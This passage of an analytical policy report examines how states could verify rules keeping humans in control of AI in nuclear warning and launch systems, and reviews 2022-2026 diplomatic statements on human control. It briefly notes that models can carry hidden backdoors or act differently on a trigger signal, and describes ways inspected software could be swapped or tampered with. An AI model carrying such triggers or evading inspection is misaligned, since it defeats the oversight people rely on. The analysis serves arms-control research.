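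Nobody can judge a trained model from its code alone, because its behaviour depends on its stored numbers. An inspector could read every line of the code behind State B's merged display without learning that the model gives the radars almost no weight. Researchers are trying to translate such numbers into concepts people can understand, but Fujimoto and Benz judge that these methods can't yet produce evidence that AI experts in general would accept. Inspectors could instead test the model on sample inputs, but they can't try every input, and someone may have trained the model to behave differently when it receives one particular signal.

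Finally, a government would worry that foreign inspectors with access to these systems could copy the software or tamper with it. With a copy of a warning model, a hostile government could test millions of fake radar tracks on its own computers until it found one that the model classified as an attack, or a way to make a real attack look harmless. The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that tampered code or corrupted training data can plant hidden backdoors, which are hard to notice because large models are opaque.

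Even complete knowledge of the software would not verify the human role, because an officer can be present and, out of automation bias, merely approve the system's recommendations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2025) raised the further concern that AI and other new technologies could make the information itself unreliable, so even an attentive human in the loop might not be enough.

### Declarations of functions and staffing

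The simplest method is to ask each state for a list of its warning centres and command posts. For each one, the state would declare which functions software performs, how many people work each shift and at which step one of them has to act. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly calls for regular reports from military officials on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and for independent audits.

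Baker explains why even a false declaration is useful, although a declaration alone proves nothing. A state that hides missiles has to lie in more detail if it must report the number at each base rather than only a total, and an inspector can expose the lie at a single base. Inspectors can also check detailed claims against other evidence. Syria, suspected of building a secret reactor, said that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Similarly, a government that declared six officers on every shift at a warning centre would struggle to explain why the centre had only two desks.

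A dishonest government could leave a site off the list or describe its software vaguely. The term "decision support", for example, could refer to a program that draws maps or one that deletes options. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) points to a partial remedy. Because private companies develop much of the technology, its standards and testing practices are partly public, and an agreement could refer to them more easily than to a classified programme. A state could then declare that its model had passed a named test.

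Perry World House also argues that the speed of AI progress is a smaller obstacle to agreements than people think, because militaries adopt new technology slowly. This is reasonable for a new warning model, which needs a long certification, but it doesn't apply to an installed system that already has an automatic setting.

Declarations would reveal which command posts matter and when they are short of staff. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But a list of the posts from which a government would order retaliation is more sensitive, because an enemy would need it to plan a decapitation strike.

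### Exercises with injected false alarms

Foreign observers could watch officers deal with a false alarm. The two governments would first agree on a set of scenarios. One might show five missiles on the satellite display and nothing on the radar. The observers would then draw a scenario at random and feed it into the host's exercise system. The officers wouldn't know whether they were facing a simulated attack or a simulated error. Observers would note how long the officers took, whether they looked at the radar data and whether they could stop the process.

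An exercise with foreign observers comes closer than any other method to testing how officers deliberate. A few successes would still be weak evidence of reliability, as they were in the real false alarms of the Cold War. The officers would also know that it was an exercise, that foreigners were present and that no lives were at risk. Shanahan warns that no simulation can capture the whole of nuclear command during a real crisis, and calls exercises "crucial, yet insufficient".

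During an observed exercise, the host could put its best officers on duty or switch off an automatic mode. It would also have good reason to keep the exercise off its live computers, since a test scenario on NORAD's live displays caused the false alarm of November 1979. But observers who see only a training system can't tell whether the live one runs the same software.

The method also helps spies, because a rival who sees which fakes the officers accept learns how to build a convincing one. The host could prevent this by using invented sensor data, but that would make the test less realistic.

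### Separate networks, one-way links and keys

Wiring is easier to inspect than software, so a rule could forbid any connection between networks that run AI and the network that carries launch orders. A person would then have to carry any decision from one to the other. Pravda.Ru, a Russian news site relaying the South China Morning Post, lists such proposals, including "data diodes", analogue fuses and mechanical controls that need two people. The article doesn't say who made the proposals, so it is poor evidence of what any government would accept.

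A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. In a simple version, an optical fibre has a light source at one end and a light sensor at the other, so the receiving side has nothing to transmit with. A diode between the sensors and a command centre lets warnings in and stops an intruder in the command centre from reaching back to the sensors. It doesn't stop a false warning from coming through, and a diode from the warning computer to the launch transmitters would be a good channel for automatic launch. Inspectors therefore have to find out where each link leads as well as which way it carries data.

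Two-person controls use keys or switches too far apart for one person to operate together. Inspectors can test them by turning one key, confirming that nothing happens, and then having two people turn both. If a launch order can reach the missiles only through those switches, people have to act before a launch. But a host could hide a small motor behind the switches, bury a second cable or send the order by radio from another post. Even without such a bypass, the keys would show only that two people acted, as Podvig's officer with his red light would.

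The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, makes it harder for states to hide additions to their facilities. According to Baker, states give the agency their facility designs, and inspectors compare the buildings with the plans during and after construction. They sometimes use equipment that can detect altered walls or nearby underground rooms. Inspectors could do the same at a new command post, but they would be much less sure about one finished decades ago inside a mountain.

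Checking that networks are separated involves less conflict between openness and security than most verification methods, although a wiring plan shows an enemy where to cut or tap the lines. The host has its own reason to separate its networks, since this protects it from hackers, and a hacker who knows about a data diode still can't send anything back through it.

### Visiting 5 sites out of 20

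Inspectors can't go everywhere, so they choose sites at random. Suppose that a state has 20 command posts and breaks the rule at 2 of them, and that inspectors visit 5. They miss the violation only if both offending posts are among the 15 they don't visit. The chance of this is 15/20 for one post and then 14/19 for the other, so the chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (15/20 × 14/19) = 1 − 210/380 ≈ 45%

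If the inspectors choose again at random every year, the chance of detection rises to about 83% over three years (1 − 0.553³). That might deter a government with a lot to lose from being caught.

The calculation assumes that the violation is still there when the inspectors arrive. Hosts need some notice, at least to arrange access to the building. Baker mentions proposals for a two-hour minimum in negotiations over IAEA inspections. That is little time to hide uranium, but it is enough to reinstall a program. The table shows the effect if the state sometimes restores the permitted software before the inspectors reach the computer, with an independent chance of success at each offending site.

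| Chance of restoring the software in time | Chance that inspectors find a violation |
|---|---|
| Never | 45% |
| 50% | 24% |
| 95% | About 2% |
| Always | 0% |

More inspections would not help in the last row, because even visiting all 20 sites would find nothing.

By contrast, a crew can't take a banned missile out of its silo and hide it in two hours without a serious risk of being noticed. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed their intermediate-range missiles, either would have needed production lines, new launchers and probably test flights to rebuild the force. This would have taken many months at least, and the other side would have had a good chance of seeing it. Fujimoto and Benz draw the same contrast between weapons that need large physical infrastructure and AI, which is digital.

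Inspectors of nuclear material face a milder version of this problem, because they can't be present all the time either. According to Baker, the IAEA stores material in containers that show if anyone has opened them and puts its own cameras on site. If nobody has touched the material since the last visit, the earlier count is still valid. Inspectors of software would need a similar way to tell whether anyone had changed it since their last visit.

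### Sealing software with a hash

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a second file with the same string. SHA-256, a widely used American hash function, turns the word "hello" into a string that begins 2cf24dba and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

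A government can use a hash to commit itself to a statement without revealing it. Suppose that in January State A wants to put on record, secretly, that four officers work its night shift. If it published the hash of "4 officers", State B could hash "1 officer", "2 officers" and so on until one matched. State A therefore appends a long random number to the statement, hashes the two together and publishes only the result, so that State B can't find the statement by guessing. If a dispute arises in March, State A reveals the statement and the random number. State B then hashes them itself, and a match shows that State A hasn't changed its answer since January, but not that the answer was true.

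*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a "Warhead Passport", a chain of cryptographic commitments that follows each warhead through its life, together with mathematical proofs that the hidden data comply with a treaty's limits. The scheme combines American and Russian hash functions so that neither country has to rely only on a function the other designed. Inspectors could still expose a false entry by looking for the warheads, but a hashed claim about software has no corresponding physical object to check.

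Inspectors could watch the host's computer hash the installed warning software, record the hash, and repeat the process months later. A match would show that the software had not changed, but not whether it could, for example, launch weapons automatically. Someone would therefore have to examine the software before the first hash was recorded. The host would be very unlikely to let foreign experts do this, and the rival would have little reason to trust the host's experts.

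Legitimate software changes would also break the match. Engineers repair security holes and retrain models, so the host state would have to announce every update or leave known holes open. The string conceals the software's contents, but the announcements would still reveal when it changed. A rival that received three new strings in a week would know that the host was altering its warning system and might wonder why.

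The host can cheat in several ways. The crudest is to keep a clean copy of the program for hashing and run a different one. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a subtler method. Most programs use ready-made code from separate files called libraries, and a setting on the computer may determine which library the program loads. If the host changes that setting, the program behaves differently but its own hash stays the same.

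### Whether inspectors can trust their own equipment

The inspectors also have to trust the device that computes the hash. In arms control, authentication means gaining confidence that verification equipment works as intended and that the host hasn't tampered with it. The host will worry that the device could record secrets and will want to examine it before the inspectors use it, which gives the host a good opportunity to tamper with it.

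According to Vavrek and colleagues, New START inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days ahead. The host could partly dismantle it in an eight-hour examination, with an inspector present, and stored it between uses. This arrangement was acceptable because the devices only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear, and inspectors could check them against a known radioactive source.

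One proposed test for more complicated devices uses secret random inputs. Before handing over a radiation detector, the inspectors run it through a random series of settings, including abnormal ones, and keep the results. When they get it back, they repeat the series and compare the results. Radioactive decay varies by chance, so the two sets never match exactly. The inspectors therefore calculate (p − p′)² ÷ (p + p′) at each energy level, where p and p′ are the two counts, and average the answers. If the counts differ only by chance, the average should be near 1. Counts of 100 and 110 give about 0.5, while 100 and 160 give about 14.

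In one attack that Vavrek and colleagues simulated, hidden code activated at the time of the inspection and duplicated 10% of the detector's readings. This could have let a host pass off a weapon missing a tenth of its nuclear material as complete. Hashing the main program would not have exposed the code, because it was in a borrowed library. The random test detected this attack and one other. Even so, Vavrek and colleagues call authentication "an open problem", and a radiation detector is simple compared with a warning centre.

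Inspectors could in principle test the host's warning software without reading its code. They would feed it the same secret set of inputs on each visit and check whether its answers had changed. The test would miss a program that behaved differently only when it received one rare signal, and inspectors would learn from the answers how the software reacts to different attacks.

### Records of human decisions

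Gubrud and Altmann thought it hopeless to prove that a weapon couldn't act alone, so they proposed proving after each use that a person had been in control. The operator's console would record what the screen showed, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands given. It would also record codes identifying the operator and the commander. These codes might be stored in physical keys that each had to guard, and the weapon wouldn't work without the keys.

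The state would keep the full record of each attack command. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is public, would store only a hash of the record and the time of the command. An international organisation would collect the hashes during inspections. A second box on the weapon would receive the hash by radio and log the moment of firing. If the command came after the shot, or there was no hash, the order could not have come from the console. If another country suspected a violation, the state could produce the record, and a matching hash would show that nobody had edited it since the hash was made.

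The scheme makes it hard to fabricate a human decision afterwards, but it can't show that the record was true when the box sealed it. A state could film an actor pressing a button while a program gave the order. Gubrud and Altmann accept that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command. A leak of the stored hashes would reveal only "strings of gibberish", as they note, but the times stored with the hashes would show when and how often the weapons fired.

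They considered their compliance measures, which include inspections, sufficient for autonomous weapons aimed at people and non-strategic targets, but expected strategic weapons to need more. The main problem in the nuclear case is that an inquiry happens after the attack. An inquiry into a drone strike can deter the next one, but few people would be left to hold an inquiry after a nuclear war. A box on a nuclear missile would also add a radio receiver and foreign-approved hardware to the weapon its owner most wants to protect.

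Their standard for good judgement doesn't fit nuclear warning either. It requires a commander to have enough information "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", but no one can recognise a missile in an infrared satellite's unprocessed signal.

Records could be more useful for false alarms, which happen in peacetime. Whenever a warning led to a threat assessment conference, the state would log who saw which display, when, and how long they took. It would hash each item separately with its own random number, so it could later reveal the times without revealing the sensor data. A rival could then ask for the times from a few conferences chosen at random. Officers who confirmed every alarm within three seconds and never opened the radar display were probably just approving, while officers who took two minutes and looked at both displays at least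 had the opportunity to think. A state could stage this too, but it would have to do so for every alarm because it wouldn't know which ones the rival would pick.

### Intelligence and whistleblowers

A rival can also collect evidence without the host's help, by intercepting messages, following purchases and recruiting officials. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expect national intelligence to reveal any violation large enough to be a serious strategic threat. Their 2013 paper explains that this is because powerful autonomous weapons need long development and extensive tests, which are hard to hide.

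American intelligence agencies noticed the test launches of Perimeter, a Soviet-built nuclear command system, but outsiders still don't know for certain whether it has an automatic mode. Human sources can be sincere and wrong, and a government could send a false defector to discredit a rival. Reports from human sources are most useful as a reason to ask for an inspection.

Recent work on AI treaties relies heavily on insiders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year. It suggests offering asylum to people who report violations and holding interviews on neutral ground. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with explanatory notes, says some people who do forbidden work are likely to be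 afraid of what they are building. An engineer told to connect a computer to nuclear missiles might have the same fear.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a state might block or alter whistleblowers' messages. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect someone whose computer has a backdoor or whose screen is in view of a camera. The paper therefore proposes that whistleblowers speak in person at a building that the verifying side guards. If many employees have to visit, the whistleblower doesn't stand out, but this would be impractical for companies with around 100,000 staff.

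Whistleblowing is probably less feasible in nuclear command than at an AI company, although one credible witness could reveal more than years of inspections. Missile-warning officers know launch procedures and the weaknesses of the sensors, and it's hard to imagine a government sending them to a private meeting in a building guarded by its main enemy. A missile-warning centre is small enough for everyone to attend such a meeting, but the small number also makes an informer easier to identify, and the penalty might be death.

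### Baker's qualified optimism

Baker studied nuclear verification to learn whether states could verify treaties on AI. He argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those states have already managed in nuclear arms control. But he limits this claim to the training of AI models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and to checks built into the chips, such as an activity log that shows tampering. The claim also depends on engineers developing checks that are secure, affordable and able to protect users' secrets.

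Baker is optimistic because training one of the largest models takes thousands of chips, which inspectors can find and count. He notes that algorithms and data are harder to track. Inspectors would have few chips to count in nuclear command, where even a small program can be dangerous. Baker's argument also concerns how developers make a model, whereas inspectors for a treaty on automation would have to check what an installed program does and what it can trigger.

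Later proposals also depend on chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections of suspicious sites and five include tamper-proof cameras. The paper's own scheme would gather AI chips in monitored facilities. Nuclear command systems, by contrast, are spread across bunkers, vehicles and aircraft so that no single attack can destroy them. Gathering them in a few monitored buildings would make a decapitation strike easier.

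Even chips may be hard to track. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that chips, unlike nuclear material, do not give off radiation that border detectors can pick up. It adds that the system for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons took decades to build and still has serious gaps.

The verification failures that Baker records apply to automation more than the successes do. IAEA inspectors at first concentrated on the sites that states declared, and they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to ones the inspectors visited, which they learned only after its defeat in 1991. Many states then gave the agency wider powers, including visits to undeclared sites and the use of cloth swabs to collect particles of nuclear material. An automatic launch computer could be hidden near an inspected site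 just as easily, and swabs could not detect its software.

### Openness against security

Governments have let inspectors near very sensitive objects before. The precautions Baker lists include escorts, covers over warheads and cameras that don't transmit live. The IAEA reported in 1998 that no leak from its confidential safeguards files had been substantiated. This is encouraging, though the agency was assessing itself.

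Command systems are harder to open to inspection than missiles, because inspectors who learn how a warning program filters radar echoes may be able to blind the system, while seeing the outside of a warhead doesn't let them disable it. The rival state that sends the inspectors doesn't want criminals or a third country to fool the host's warning system, since the host might retaliate against the rival's cities. In a war, however, the rival might want to disable the system itself, and the host can't know which of these interests will guide how the rival uses what its inspectors learned.

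Verification could confirm a fact without exposing the secret behind it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* describes a way to do this for warheads. Neutrons pass through the object, and the equipment in effect measures only differences, so it never records the sensitive design.

The closest idea for software is an AI system that would read secret material and report only a conclusion that is safe to share, such as whether the code allows a launch without human involvement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates such tools as moderately feasible and one to four years away. Both governments would have to trust the AI system, which raises the problem of authentication again. They would also need to know that the code it read was the code in use.

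Verification would be harder in a crisis. Baker notes that START I let a country suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its forces to protect them. A treaty on automation would probably need a similar clause, since no government would keep foreign inspectors in its command posts when it expected an attack. But a crisis is also when the president would switch to automatic mode in the system Lowther and McGiffin describe.

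### Which rules states could check

*AI and Nuclear Command*, a November 2026 feature from the Arms Control Association, argues that agreements must turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. A rival could check some of these safeguards much better than others. The ratings below assume that the inspected state accepts some inspections but keeps its code secret.

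| Rule | Could a rival check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear weapons on large uncrewed craft | Well | They have no room for a crew and take years to build |
| Two-person mechanical controls at declared launch centres | Well | Inspectors can see and test them |
| No link between AI and launch networks at declared sites | Partly | Inspectors can trace known cables but may miss a hidden one |
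| Separate satellite and radar displays | Partly | Software may have altered the data before it reaches the screens |
| Officers able to reject false alarms | Partly | Exercises are few, and the host can prepare for them |
| No unannounced change to approved software | Partly | A hash covers only the file that the host presents |
| No automatic launch mode anywhere | Not at all | A copy can be hidden at another site or reinstalled in minutes |
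| A ceiling on how far software analyses warnings or narrows options | Not at all | Checking it would require the models and their data |
| A leader who deliberates before deciding | Not at all | No foreign observer would be in the room |

Rules on equipment can be verified most reliably. The rules that cannot be verified include the ban on automatic launch, which most nuclear-armed states could accept without giving up much. Inspectors could still support that ban indirectly by checking keys and network links at declared sites. To cheat, a state would then have to build a hidden second route to its missiles instead of changing a setting, and the engineers who built it would know about it.

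## Declarations and shared norms on human control

Governments that want a ban on automatic launch can declare one, even if rivals could not directly check compliance. They make such declarations to try to establish a norm, a shared expectation of how states should behave, whether or not it is legally binding. Since 2022, several nuclear-armed states have endorsed a norm of human control, under which humans, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they have not agreed on what it requires.

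### What a norm can do without inspectors

A norm has its most direct effect inside the government that adopts it. Once a president has promised that a person will make any decision to use nuclear weapons, officials can write the promise into the requirements for new software. An engineer ordered to connect a warning computer to the launch transmitters can ask who approved the exception. This works best if the wording is specific, because nobody can test software for "human control" until someone defines it with a requirement such as "no program may generate a valid launch order".

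Declarations give other governments grounds for complaint. In January 2022 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council affirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and began hinting at nuclear use. That November the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia and China, declared the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Governments that would not condemn the invasion could still object to the threats. It is unknown whether this affected Russia's plans.

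A norm can also become law. In 1963, after the United States and the Soviet Union each said they did not intend to put nuclear weapons in orbit, the UN General Assembly called on all states not to do so. The resolution had no legal force and no inspectors, but less than four years later the Outer Space Treaty made the rule binding. The treaty did not settle what "in orbit" meant, however. The Soviet Union then deployed a missile that could enter orbit and come down before completing a full circuit, and the US government accepted that this did not break the treaty.

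The 1963 norm against putting nuclear weapons in orbit was easy to agree on because neither superpower badly wanted them there. A norm against automatic launch has a similar advantage. Several states do want software that merges and interprets warning data, so a norm against it would be harder to agree on.

### Approving a launch and deliberating about it

A norm of human authorisation requires that a person approve any use of a nuclear weapon. The leader of the imagined State B meets this norm, even though the leader only approves or rejects one recommendation. A norm of human deliberation would also require that the person have enough time, independent information and the freedom to refuse.

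Each condition guards against a different way approval can become a formality. A leader with too little time can only accept or reject what he is shown. Independent information can give him a reason to reject it. Freedom to refuse means that nothing launches if he says no or doesn't respond, and that an aide who doubts the warning can say so without risking his career.

Promising deliberation is a much bigger commitment. A missile launched from a nearby submarine leaves a president no time to weigh his options, so a government that promised deliberation in every case would have to change its war plans to rule out launching on warning of such an attack. Better software could avoid this change only if it saved several minutes.

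It is also ambiguous who should have the freedom to refuse. Few officials would object to a president overruling a machine, but armed forces train missile crews to carry out valid orders, and most would reject a rule that let the crews decide. A workable norm might protect this freedom only for the leader and the people who assess the warning.

Recent warnings about AI are mostly about deliberation, even when the speakers call for human control. Karim (2026) reports in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons* that the concern at a December 2026 forum of nuclear disarmament advocates was that AI could leave decision-makers less time to weigh their options and defuse a crisis. Daryl Kimball adds in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) that speed may weaken human oversight of both the decision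 and the plans behind it. For example, a president could think carefully about four options without knowing that software had removed a fifth months earlier.

Kimball also quotes the head of STRATCOM, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse and interpret large streams of data. Using AI this way is compatible with a promise that a human will authorise any launch. Whether it also allows for deliberation depends on what the analysts still check themselves, which the statement does not specify.

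### The wording from 2022 to 2026

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest commitment in a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to early warning and intelligence, where State B's problems begin. But each government can decide which actions are "critical", and "involvement" is a low standard, which an officer would meet just by switching on the program that merges the sensor data.

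The American and British governments also made the promise separately, in different words. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for decisions to begin or end nuclear use. In a policy on military AI from the same year, Britain promised "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, which suggests control by an elected leader rather than an officer.

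The United States then tried to spread the commitment. In February 2023 it published a draft Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy that included almost the same nuclear clause. The final version, from November 2023, left it out. More than 50 states have endorsed that version, but not Russia or China. The clause may have been dropped because countries without nuclear weapons didn't want to endorse a phrase like "sovereign decisions", which treats nuclear use as a state's right. That explanation is somewhat weakened by the fact that about 60 countries accepted a similar clause at a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, though the Seoul text added that the clause did not prejudice the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons.

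The Political Declaration lacks the nuclear clause, but states that endorse it agree to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and resist automation bias. The 2022 commitment has no such provision. This training is a step towards deliberation, although the provision covers military AI in general and a short course could satisfy it.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in a sentence that both governments published. It covers only the decision, so a state could let software interpret the warning, draft the options and transmit the order without contradicting it. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute still considers it an important point of agreement, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US, China security experts propose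 nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. But she noted in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems.

A month after the Biden-Xi statement, the US Congress wrote a version of the commitment into law. The annual defence act made it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, among them the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This wording protects human control when crews carry out a launch order, but it does little about the software that shapes what the president believes before giving one. A 2023 bill, which Congress didn't pass, would have gone further by denying federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A funding ban would have been easier to enforce than a statement of policy, because auditors can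 trace spending even when foreign inspectors can't see the software.

In December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/23, on the possible risks of integrating AI into the command, control and communications of nuclear weapons. More than 100 states voted for it, while the United States and Russia voted against. The United States has made its own commitments to human control, so its vote is poor evidence that it wants machines to launch missiles. The vote does show that a government can accept the principle in its own statements and still oppose other states' wording of it.

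The 2026 NPT review conference, which might have produced a text that both nuclear and non-nuclear states accepted, ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*, 2026). It therefore left no agreed language on AI or anything else. The 2022 conference also ended without consensus, and the American, British and French commitment remains only a promise by those three governments.

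### Three versions of Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, China, and the two then met Vladimir Putin. The three accounts of what the leaders agreed about machines and nuclear weapons differ.

The strongest claim comes from Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026) reports that he told CNBC that, under the two presidents' agreement, people would always be "involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and it would not be "autonomous for major military actions". SI stands for superintelligence, which is what Trump and his officials call AI (Rediff, 2026). Nuclear use is surely a major military action, so a ban on autonomy there would be clear enough. But if a machine makes the decision and a human is merely involved, as the first phrase suggests, the human has a smaller role than in the Biden-Xi statement.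 Bessent was speaking on television, though, and probably didn't choose his words with a treaty in mind.

The Chinese account is more general. According to the English version in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it always remains under human control. The account does not record that Trump agreed, and Xi's remarks don't mention military decisions or nuclear weapons. In Xinhua's Chinese-language readout, Trump lists superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

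Xi had already used the same words in his September talks with Trump in Washington, as Stan (2026) reported in *‘Always under human control’*. A phrase that a government repeats at each meeting is its standing position, so its use in November is weak evidence of a new agreement on military AI.

The only joint text was the declaration by all three leaders, which Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives in full. It does not mention AI. Its four points cover United Nations reform, refined fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war. On nuclear war, the leaders reaffirmed that it "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The American, Russian and Chinese governments each published a version, and Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin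 agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, found that the versions were similar and differed mainly in the order of the names. The gap therefore can't be explained by one country's translation leaving out a sentence on AI.

No written statement released after the talks included what Bessent described, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Trump said only that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The presidents most likely talked about the subject and broadly agreed, but an oral understanding that only one side describes gives officials very little to work from.

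The table sets the main statements against the steps of a nuclear decision.

| Statement | Informing the decision | Making it | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain and France, 2022 | Human control and involvement in "critical" actions | Left to each state as a "sovereign" decision | Human control and involvement in "critical" actions |
| Political Declaration, final text, 2023 | No nuclear rule | No nuclear rule | No nuclear rule |
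| Biden and Xi, 2024 | Not covered | Human control | Not covered |
| US defence act, 2024 | Not clearly covered | Assumes that the president decides | "Positive human actions" |
| Trump and Xi, according to Bessent, 2026 | Not covered | Humans "involved" | No autonomy for "major" actions |
| Trump, Xi and Putin, 2026 | AI not mentioned | AI not mentioned | AI not mentioned |

Only the 2022 commitment covers the information that reaches a leader, and none of the statements guarantees the leader a minimum time to decide or a second source of information.

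### Where governments stand

Russia has made the least specific commitment of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Its nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision on nuclear use to the president. That is a form of human control, but it leaves open what machines may do once he has acted. Putin could send Perimeter's preliminary command, leave the remaining steps to equipment and still maintain that the president had decided. Russia has no general objection to binding law on new technology. At the 2026 session of the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, it proposed a resolution favouring a binding treaty on cybersecurity, according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*. France and Ukraine opposed it, partly because they distrusted Moscow's motives.

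China supports human control in broad terms and usually applies it to all weapons or all AI. Shen Jian, its disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that military AI could raise the risk of miscalculation and that weapons should remain under human control. The Straits Times reports that China's foreign ministry handles AI in the same department as nuclear weapons, while in the United States several agencies share responsibility for AI. China also insists that AI safety must not become a pretext for technological barriers, by which it presumably means American restrictions on chips. It is much less willing to discuss warhead numbers. China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports, and has always refused three-way talks on reductions. A norm on human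 control suits China because it would not stop China from narrowing that gap.

India endorsed the principle at the First Committee on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for the delegation, said that AI in nuclear command "raises real questions" and that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons. News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026) describes this as a call for a human in the loop, though the remarks it quotes cover only the decision to use the weapons. India also restated its no-first-use policy and its long-standing call for states to take missiles off alert and remove their targets. Of these measures, taking missiles off alert would do the most to allow deliberation.

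Pakistan told the same committee that armed forces already use AI to identify targets and that without human control the technology could make difficult problems worse. PressAfrik reports this as part of a debate on military AI in general, so it isn't a commitment about Pakistan's own nuclear command. Unlike India, Pakistan has not promised no first use of nuclear weapons.

American officials told the committee that the United Nations was the wrong place to discuss superintelligence in the military domain. This fits Trump's broader opposition to "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted by VOA. A private understanding with Xi is easier to reconcile with that view than a UN resolution. Supporters of international rules are looking to the next summit on military AI, in Nairobi in April 2027.

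Votes in the First Committee are a poor guide to what governments think of AI, because disputes about disarmament also affect them. In October 2026 the committee adopted Japan's yearly resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons by 150 votes to 7. China and Russia voted against it, and the United States and France abstained. A resolution that combined a rule on AI with a demand for disarmament would probably lose the votes of some governments that accept the rule.

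### Whether human control legitimises nuclear use

Some advocates of disarmament worry that requiring a human to decide on nuclear use suggests that a human decision to use nuclear weapons can be acceptable. A government could then present its arsenal as responsible because people control it, although human control would not make a nuclear attack less destructive. The phrase "sovereign decisions" in the 2022 commitment gives this worry some support.

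The parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons altogether, endorsed the norm even though they have the most reason to reject it on these grounds. At their first review conference, on 4 December 2026, the 75 parties warned about AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems and called on the nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. They said in the same declaration that it was "imperative" to end reliance on nuclear weapons immediately. They evidently saw human control as a precaution while the weapons still exist.

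That seems the better view. The laws of war also restrict how armies fight without approving of the war. Abolition could take decades, and an accidental launch in the meantime would harm countries that had no part in the decision. The wording still matters. A rule that "no machine may order the use of nuclear weapons" restricts machines without giving humans a right to order it. A clause like Seoul's, which preserves the goal of disarmament, adds nothing to what the nuclear-armed states have already accepted in the NPT.

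Non-nuclear states have limited influence over any of this. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the December conference, though 26 signatories and 46 observers attended. *Latin America's Long Game* (Anduiza, 2026) looks back to a more encouraging precedent, the treaty that Latin American governments drafted in Mexico City in the 1960s. The treaty made the region free of nuclear weapons, and in a protocol the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT bound themselves not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Although no inspector can verify such a promise in advance, non-nuclear states could ask for one on automatic launch in the same legal form.

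### The proposals of Sisson and Jiang

In September 2026 Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University suggested how the American and Chinese governments could make the norm more precise. Both participate in a dialogue between American and Chinese experts that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The Straits Times reports that the dialogue's work helps to inform official talks. Neither government has publicly endorsed Sisson and Jiang's proposals.

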